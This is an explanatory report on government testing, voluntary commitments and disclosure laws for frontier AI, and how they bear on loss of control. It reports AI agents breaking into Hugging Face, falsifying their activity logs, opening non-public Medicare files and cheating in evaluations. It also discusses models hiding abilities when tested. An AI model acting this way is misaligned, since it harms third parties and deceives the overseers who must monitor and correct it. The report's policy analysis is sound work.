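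AISI's share is 29%, or about 17% of the wider AI package, which techUK's *Budget Bytes* puts at more than £700 million. Testing will get only part of this, because AISI must also use the money for research and technical standards. Professional Security's *Budget comments* mentions a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue agents. This work is more closely related to loss of control than most of the package, but it will start only after an incident.

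Some American lawmakers want CAISI to grow too. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill provides $20 million a year, but Obernolte told Kratsios at a House hearing in July that the centre needed closer to $100 million, FedScoop reports. Kratsios agreed that more money would help, since experts in testing can earn far more in the private sector. A statute would make it harder for a future administration to abolish the centre, but would not oblige anyone to follow its advice.

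### The order of 2 June 2026

The most ambitious American testing scheme came from the Trump administration, which had promised not to interfere with the industry. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used operating systems and web browsers, and officials began to consider checks on models before release. An early draft of an executive order would have made these checks compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

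By late May the draft executive order was voluntary, and the White House had invited AI executives to watch Trump sign it. The White House cancelled the ceremony after Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, campaigned against the order overnight. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Sacks dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", and that Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to America's lead over China. On 2 June Trump signed a nearly identical text. The main change cut the maximum length of government access from 90 days to 30. Companies had pushed for 14, according to Geo News (2026).

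A legal summary on Mondaq sets out the terms. The scheme has five steps:

1. A developer volunteers a model for evaluation.
2. Federal agencies use a classified benchmark to measure how well it can carry out cyber operations.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
4. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
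5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, which can use the model to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. It contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the selection process against companies that had quarrelled with the administration. The concern was realistic because the Pentagon had recently labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and the two sides were in court.

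The agencies had 60 days to design the framework, and an official confirmed on 3 August that they had finished (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House did not release the document, the measures it would use or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). There is a stronger case for keeping the benchmark secret than the start date, because developers could train their models to do well on published questions, and the questions might reveal what the NSA knows about breaking into computers.

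*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a test of hacking ability, and this focus is its main limitation as a response to loss of control. Hacking ability is relevant, because a model that escaped its developer would probably need to break into other computers. But a model that is good at hacking may follow instructions reliably, and one below the NSA's threshold might still mislead the people supervising it. The framework's timetable is also based on a model's planned release to partners, and a company could use the model in its own research for months before that.

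OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all welcomed the order. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that the scheme was voluntary in name only and could lead to wider government control over AI. Both objections are plausible because the scheme's effect depends on how much pressure officials put on companies, and a voluntary arrangement sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for that pressure.

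### Claude Mythos: one model, two institutes

The Mythos models show how testing works when a government is alarmed. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, instead of releasing it to the public, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. It later expanded access to about 200 organisations. The UK security minister, Dan Jarvis, said at a conference in Glasgow that AISI had been working with Anthropic on its latest model, Futurescot reported.

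AISI tracks hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete without help. Length is a useful measure because a long attack has many stages, and the model has to plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them. A series of scores, unlike a single score, shows how quickly frontier models are improving. According to ITPro, AISI found that the strongest models released since February are improving even faster than earlier ones. The British tests therefore produced a list of weaknesses that Anthropic could act on and a trend that AISI could report to ministers.

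The American tests appear to have had less effect. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them offline for a time. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, and that officials briefed Fall on what it could do. But the decision to impose the controls came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Bessent and Wiles later pressed for the models' return, and CAISI's findings appear to have had little influence on either the controls or the return.

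This case was unusual, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon makes it hard to generalise from. But it shows that a government can have good testers and still make its most important decision about a model without relying on them, a problem that a larger budget for CAISI would not have solved.

### Testing for loss of control

Testers cannot safely stage a real loss of control, so they look for abilities and tendencies that could contribute to one. The abilities include working unaided for long periods, getting past security measures and avoiding detection. One such tendency is trying to get round a restriction without being asked. Testers can also test the controls, for example by checking whether monitoring catches a model that misbehaves.

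Abilities are easier to measure than tendencies. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can. Tendencies depend much more on the situation, so a model that behaves well in a hundred tests may still behave badly in a new situation. A dangerous ability also does not prove a dangerous tendency, and a model may do poorly only because the testers gave it the wrong tools or too little time. Tests can therefore reveal a possible danger more easily than they can show that a model is safe.

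CAISI does some relevant work despite its narrower remit. For example, NIST's page on the centre features a research post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. Cheating distorts scores and can also do damage outside the test, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke out of the test in July.

### Public money for alignment research

Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but making it safe takes further research. Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, even when they become too capable for people to check every action. Governments have reason to fund it because a company may neglect work that benefits its rivals as much as itself.

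AISI leads the main British programme, the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems transparent, responsive to human oversight and faithful to the goals people give them. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million, according to DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its backers include Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropic funds. Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser sit on its advisory board.

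Four months earlier, DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced a smaller fund of £5 million for work on AI security, in grants of up to £200,000. One of its four themes was human oversight, including controls that let people monitor autonomous systems and intervene. If every grant were the maximum, the fund would support 25 projects across the four themes.

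These sums are small for a problem that ministers now call urgent. AISI's £240 million was 12% of the £2 billion that the 2025 Spending Review gave to the government's AI plan, while Bengio and colleagues wanted a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The comparison is rough, because the £2 billion also pays for computing capacity and support for British companies, and AISI does more than alignment. But it suggests that the UK is well short of what they wanted. In the US, CAISI's remit includes collaborative research on security, but its $10 million a year leaves little for grants.

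### Objections to voluntary testing

The most obvious weakness is that companies can refuse testing. The leading laboratories have mostly agreed to it, and the lawyers writing on Mondaq expect the American framework to become close to compulsory, since a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny from security officials. This pressure works best on companies that want government contracts or goodwill. It may not get testers enough time or deep enough access to the model, and it could disappear if a president lost interest. Some British critics therefore want a legal right of access.

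Testers also cannot block a release. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the June order but said the government needed the power "to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable national security risk". Opponents usually argue that officials might misuse such a power or slow useful work for little benefit. The Mythos episode weakens that argument, because the administration restricted a model anyway, without published criteria. A law that specified what evidence officials needed to block a release could give companies more protection than they have now.

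Pre-release tests may also come too late if the danger arises when a company starts using a model internally. An institute can test the model before internal use begins only if the developer offers it that early. Developers reasonably worry about sharing unfinished work, since a leak could expose trade secrets or even the model. Stronger security at the institutes would reduce that risk.

The hardest problem is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. It might then behave well because of the test, or hide an ability by doing badly on purpose. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, read a record of the model's steps, and compare its behaviour before and after release, which CAISI's agreements allow. These measures help, but a more capable model may be better at spotting the remaining differences between a test and real use. Good test results therefore become less reassuring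 as models improve, and more testing of the same kind will not fully solve the problem.

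## Promises that companies have made to governments

AI companies have promised governments other things besides access for testers. A voluntary commitment is a public promise to do something the law does not require. It usually begins when a government wants companies to act before a legislature can pass a law. Officials or executives draft a short text that is general enough for rival companies to sign, then announce it with the signatories' names. Each company decides how to carry out the commitment. A company that does nothing is not fined, but it may lose goodwill and make a law more likely.

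The three main examples differ in who wrote them and in whether anyone checks.

| | White House commitments, July 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted it | The Biden White House, with the companies | The UK and South Korean governments, with the companies | Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, with help from Nvidia's Jensen Huang and officials |
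| Companies | 7 at first, later 16 | 16 at first, later 20 | 6 |
| Main promise | Test models before release, guard them against theft and report on them | Publish a safety framework, and stop if the risk stays too high | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Who checks | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | An auditor that the company hires |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

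### The White House commitments of July 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the first commitment, which is the most relevant to loss of control, the companies promised that their own staff and outsiders would red-team models for dangers including biological weapons, hacking and "autonomous system control".

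They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to obtain the model. The other commitments were to reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what models can do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. All eight were to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

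The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than each company's own best model.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether the companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 decisions. They initially disagreed on about a quarter of these, largely because the commitments were vague, and the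 whole team settled the disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which is too high if eleven companies scored zero.) Some of the eleven develop few models of their own, so the promise was a poor fit for them. The second-lowest average was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to show that they shared non-public information with the government, and the only ones to show that their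 red-teaming covered every danger on the list. The highest average, 92.2% for labelling AI-generated content, is inflated because Wang and colleagues gave full marks to companies that made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label.

A company could score zero on a commitment in this study and still have kept it, because the researchers counted only public proof. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. Actual compliance could therefore be higher than 53%. It could also be lower, because the researchers took the companies' documents at face value. A point also does not show that the promise changed what a company did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they may have done so anyway because it is good advertising.

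### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

At a summit in Seoul ten months later, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group was more international than the American one and included Mistral in France, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI in China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out the thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, how the company would keep its models below them, and what it would do if a model crossed one. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold.

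That last clause is the strongest promise in the three texts, and it covers development as well as release. Its weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds, so a company could keep the promise by setting them so high that it never reaches them.

By late 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, though one of them, Elon Musk's xAI, had only a draft ready for the Paris deadline. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices already found among the twelve would have scored 52%, so a lack of ideas explains only part of the gap.

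These figures are not directly comparable with the 53% for the White House commitments, because the criteria came from outside the Seoul text and a company could score badly without breaking any promise in it. But one of the most common gaps, the failure to specify the capabilities at which a company would pause development, does affect a Seoul promise. Most companies had this gap, which makes it hard to know when the clause about stopping would apply.

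Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety information weeks later. That August, Time reported that about 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring the commitments, which made no one responsible for settling such disputes.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reports by Semafor and Politico, traces the accord to a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, where Zuckerberg sat beside the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang helped win over the other guests before a White House lunch on 29 September. The process took about a week.

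The six who signed the accord were Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign, although both companies had made the 2023 commitments.

Each signatory agreed to four layers of controls:

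1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The areas named are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls and monitoring work, and see that someone fixes any problems.
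3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent body makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the staff and the auditor, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The wording, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, makes one important improvement on the 2023 text by covering models in training. The June 2026 order on testing, by contrast, applies only when a release is planned. The first layer targets the kind of break-in that OpenAI's agents carried out in July.

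The third layer is weaker than it looks. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord sets up no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the Accord leaves open who is qualified to do the work, what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise and still hire the firm that helped design its controls, or give the auditor a task too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but her examples are plausible whatever her motives. The auditor's reports go to the board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings or send them to the government.

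For two months the companies showed little sign of carrying out the Accord, whose original text had no timetable. On 3 December officials met the six signatories and announced some deadlines, listed in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

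The dates are an improvement because outsiders can now see whether a company is late. But the auditors arrive a month before the standards, so at first they may have little to audit against. The law firm Crowell & Moring observes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that many developers already have internal safety teams, so the easiest milestone may also change the least. Nobody will be able to judge the quality of the audits until at least one company has completed one and described it publicly.

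### How Anthropic changed its promise

Companies can also revise a promise after making it. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and the policy later served as its safety framework under the Seoul commitments. The policy set the level of protection required at each level of capability. If a model was about to reach a capability level before Anthropic had the required protection, the company would pause until it did. Supporters of voluntary commitments often cited this pledge because it was specific and keeping it would have required a sacrifice from Anthropic.

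Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would now hold back a model for lack of safeguards only if the company had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic instead promised to publish Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the protections it plans to build.

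Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone might make the world less safe. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. It also argued that the evidence on whether a model had crossed a threshold was more ambiguous than it had expected, that it could not achieve some of the highest protections without help from governments or other companies, and that politics had moved away from regulation and towards competition.

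The first argument is the prisoner's dilemma again, and it has some merit. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. The pledge had since become harder to keep, which is when a promise of this kind matters most. The new policy is also difficult to reconcile with the Seoul clause about not developing a model whose risks stay above the threshold. Anthropic might reply that it sets its own thresholds and can revise them, and critics would find no good answer to that in the Seoul text.

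Anthropic announced the change and explained its reasons in more detail than most companies would. Readers can compare the two versions to see what it gave up, which they can't do for a company that never wrote down when it would stop.

### Are voluntary promises worth having?

Critics usually object that these promises are not binding. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can also make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing, which may weaken the demand for a law. This risk seems higher when the companies write the text themselves, as Zuckerberg did, and when the president presents the result as "self-policing" by an industry that needs no regulator.

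Defenders reply that companies can make promises quickly. The seven companies made theirs in July 2023, three months before President Biden's executive order and more than two years before California's law on frontier developers. Promises can also outlast official rules, since nobody withdrew the 2023 commitments when Trump revoked that order. Companies in several countries can sign the same text, as they did in Seoul, without waiting for their legislatures to agree.

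Lawmakers can also use companies' promises as a model for legislation. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which is the central idea of the Seoul commitments. Crowell & Moring find many of the Accord's principles in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, although the signatories accepted only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. This is probably the best argument for voluntary commitments, because companies that try a practice first show that it is feasible and find it harder to claim later that a law requiring it would ruin them. The argument holds only if a legislature then passes such a law, which Congress has not yet done.

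The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warn may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. The legal risk could deter companies from cooperating, or they could use it as an excuse to do little.

A voluntary promise can become enforceable once a company makes it to the public. US consumer law forbids deceptive business practices, and a company that advertises a safeguard it does not have may be deceiving its customers. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that law and is now investigating several AI companies. It often settles deception cases with an order that requires the company to do what it claimed, and a company that breaks the order can be fined. State attorneys general have similar powers.

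This route is better suited to claims that an investigator can check, such as a statement that an outside firm has audited a model. A promise of "robust" controls is much harder to disprove, so the law gives companies a reason to stay vague. The commission would also have to show that the claim mattered to consumers, who may not choose a chatbot for its developer's policy on loss of control. The law against deception also doesn't stop a company from changing its policy. Because Anthropic announced its revision, the commission would probably have to show that the company broke the old pause pledge while it was still in force.

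## Legal duties to disclose risks and report incidents

A disclosure law requires a company to publish its safety framework and lets the government sue if the company stays silent or misleads the public. Without such a law, a company can drop a promise to publish. The United States had a limited federal disclosure duty from October 2023 to January 2025. California has had a broader one since January 2026, and New York's starts on 1 January 2027. The UK has no such duty. Both state laws define a reportable incident narrowly, and California officials did not think the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on another company qualified.

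### The federal reporting rule, 2023 to 2025

President Biden created the first binding duty when he signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models. The companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and share the results of red-team tests. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception.

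Until the department set its own technical test, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to require these reports, as the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, noted in a critique. He used a different power for foreign customers of American cloud companies. His message to Congress, in *House Document 118-75*, linked a national emergency over malicious hacking to record-keeping on foreigners who train large models.

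President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but never finished them, so the legal basis remained largely untested. The order had required companies to report plans and test results, but had not specifically required them to report accidents.

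### Two state laws with nearly the same text

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

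The amendments replaced almost all of the original act. The first version is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The new version, in the Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies long passages of SB 53 word for word. Cooley, another law firm, calls the amendments a substantial overhaul in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

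| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as first signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | Planned for 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some smaller models derived from these | Same as SB 53 |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Over $100 million spent on computation for training | Same as SB 53 |
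| Scale of catastrophe | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 100 people, or at least $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
| Publication | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Safety and security protocol | Same as SB 53, with more detail in the framework |
| Internal use | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Counts as deployment, except for development and testing | Same as SB 53, but the state must agree to any other schedule |
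| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | No | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, mainly for risk staff | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

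New York's amendments to its Act removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, but they also added some duties. Large developers must report to the state on the risks of internal use, and they may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement of who owns the company and whom officials can contact. They also share the cost of a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will run the scheme. The Act gives that office no power to refuse a filing, so the scheme is a register rather than a licensing system.

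The amendments also changed which companies have the heaviest duties by replacing a test based on computation with one based on revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. This spares small firms most of the rules, but a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could also avoid them while training a very powerful model. Smaller developers must still publish basic facts about their models and report incidents. But both penalty clauses apply only to large developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a small developer that ignored these duties.

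The threshold of 10^26 operations will also become outdated. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, estimates in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that the efficiency of training methods often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, after 32 months a developer could match a model trained at the threshold using a quarter of the computation, and the law would not apply to the new model. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

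### What the companies must disclose

Each large developer must publish a safety framework on its website, with capability thresholds like those in the Seoul commitments. The framework must also explain how the company uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that models evade oversight. New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California requires it only to describe its approach.

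Neither state sets the thresholds or decides how much risk is acceptable. But a large developer must comply with its own framework, and the state attorney general can sue if it doesn't. This enforceable duty is the main difference from the Seoul commitments. A company can still weaken its framework, as Anthropic weakened its scaling policy in February, but it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. The duty to comply could lead companies to write vaguer frameworks, which are harder to violate.

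With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may put these in a system card, which most leading companies already produce. It may remove trade secrets and security information if it describes what it removed and why. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable mistakes made in good faith.

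The rules on internal use matter most for recursive self-improvement. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months unless they arrange another schedule, which in California the developer can choose if it is reasonable. Officials do not receive the assessment itself, and the summary is exempt from public records laws. The summaries give the state some view of a developer's internal work, but their coverage depends on what the developer decides to assess.

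### How the laws treat loss of control

Neither law defines loss of control, but both list a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one of three ways a catastrophic risk can arise. The other two are a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. In all three cases, the risk counts only if a single incident could cause harm on the scale in the table, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

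Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which both laws define as any of four events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

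The deception clause is the only one that can apply when nobody has been harmed. It exempts tests designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour, because developers run many such tests and learn from them.

California's definition was broader until late in the legislative process. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists amendments that narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the legislature weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. New York's bill at the time would have required a report whenever a model acted on its own without a user's request, or technical controls failed critically, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. New York dropped that definition in 2026 and adopted California's.

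### Whistleblowers, penalties and the British position

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, because officials may learn of a problem from staff before the company reports it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

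The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* objects that it excludes thousands of junior staff, as well as freelancers and outside partners. This is a little too broad, because SB 53 preserves other employees' right to report violations under an older California statute, but an engineer outside the safety team who notices a danger that breaks no law has less protection. The penalty for retaliation is also small, at $10,000 per violation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. New York's final Act has no whistleblower protection, although earlier drafts did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute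 Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Other penalties are modest too. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

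The UK has no equivalent of either Act. No British statute requires a developer to publish a safety framework, report on internal use or tell the government that it has lost control of a model. General laws cover parts of the problem. For instance, a company must usually tell the data protection regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours, and workers who report a danger to health or safety have some protection from dismissal. These laws apply to leaks and hazards of any kind, but an incident that exposed no personal data and endangered nobody could go unreported.

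### A worked example: the Australian Medicare files

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

SB 53 was in force throughout, and OpenAI is large enough that all of the law's duties apply to it. But the event almost certainly did not meet the definition of a critical safety incident. The agent opened files rather than model weights, no deaths or injuries are known, and the harm was far below the scale of a catastrophe. The deception clause does not easily apply either, since opening another organisation's files does not by itself deceive the developer. It could apply only if the agent had also hidden its actions from OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

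The table shows how each rule would have worked. The deadlines are ranges because OpenAI could have learned of the event on any day from 1 to 31 August.

| Rule | In force in August 2026? | Would the event have counted? | Deadline if it had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | No, rescinded in January 2025 | No, the order covered plans and tests | None for incidents |
| SB 53 | Yes | Almost certainly not | 16 August to 15 September |
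| RAISE Act as first signed | No, amended in March 2026 | Possibly | 4 August to 3 September |
| RAISE Act as amended | No, starts in January 2027 | Almost certainly not | 4 August to 3 September |
| UK law | No frontier AI law | No | None |

The first version of the RAISE Act comes closest. The agent may well have done something that no user requested. But the state would still have had to decide whether opening the files was evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses, and people could reasonably disagree about that.

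If the event had counted, a report on 10 September would have met California's deadline only if OpenAI had learned of the event on or after 26 August. It would have missed New York's deadline either way. At least 44 days passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. A shorter deadline would not have reduced that part of the delay, because neither law requires a developer to report an incident it has not noticed.

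In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). According to the Spanish-language Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past other organisations' security and expose confidential information. This might address the slow discovery, but the law would also need to require developers to report what the monitoring found.

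### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack, which grew out of an internal test at OpenAI, was much more serious. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His conclusion is defensible, but the Act's text does not compel it. It is well supported on harm, because there were no known injuries and no sign of damage near $1 billion. It is less certain under the deception clause. Outside investigators from METR, a research non-profit, found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to mislead the people monitoring them. The exception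 for tests designed to provoke deceit may not apply, because this test was meant to measure hacking skill. A regulator would still have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the Act does not explain how to judge that.

If the attack had been reportable and OpenAI had discovered it on the day of its announcement, California would have required a report by 5 August and New York, had its Act been in force, by 24 July. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May. New York's 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, so a company that waited until it had finished investigating could miss the deadline.

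The first version of the RAISE Act would probably have covered the attack, because the agents did things nobody had asked for and the controls on them failed. Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered it too. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

### Enforcement so far

It is hard to tell how well SB 53 is working. By 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send legislators its first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, as the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* confirms. Even then, the figures will be anonymous and aggregated. From that date, the attorney general must publish a similar report on whistleblowers' complaints. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date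 if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and argued that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The two sides disagreed about the meaning of an ambiguous passage that OpenAI had written, which illustrates how difficult it may be to hold a company to its own framework.

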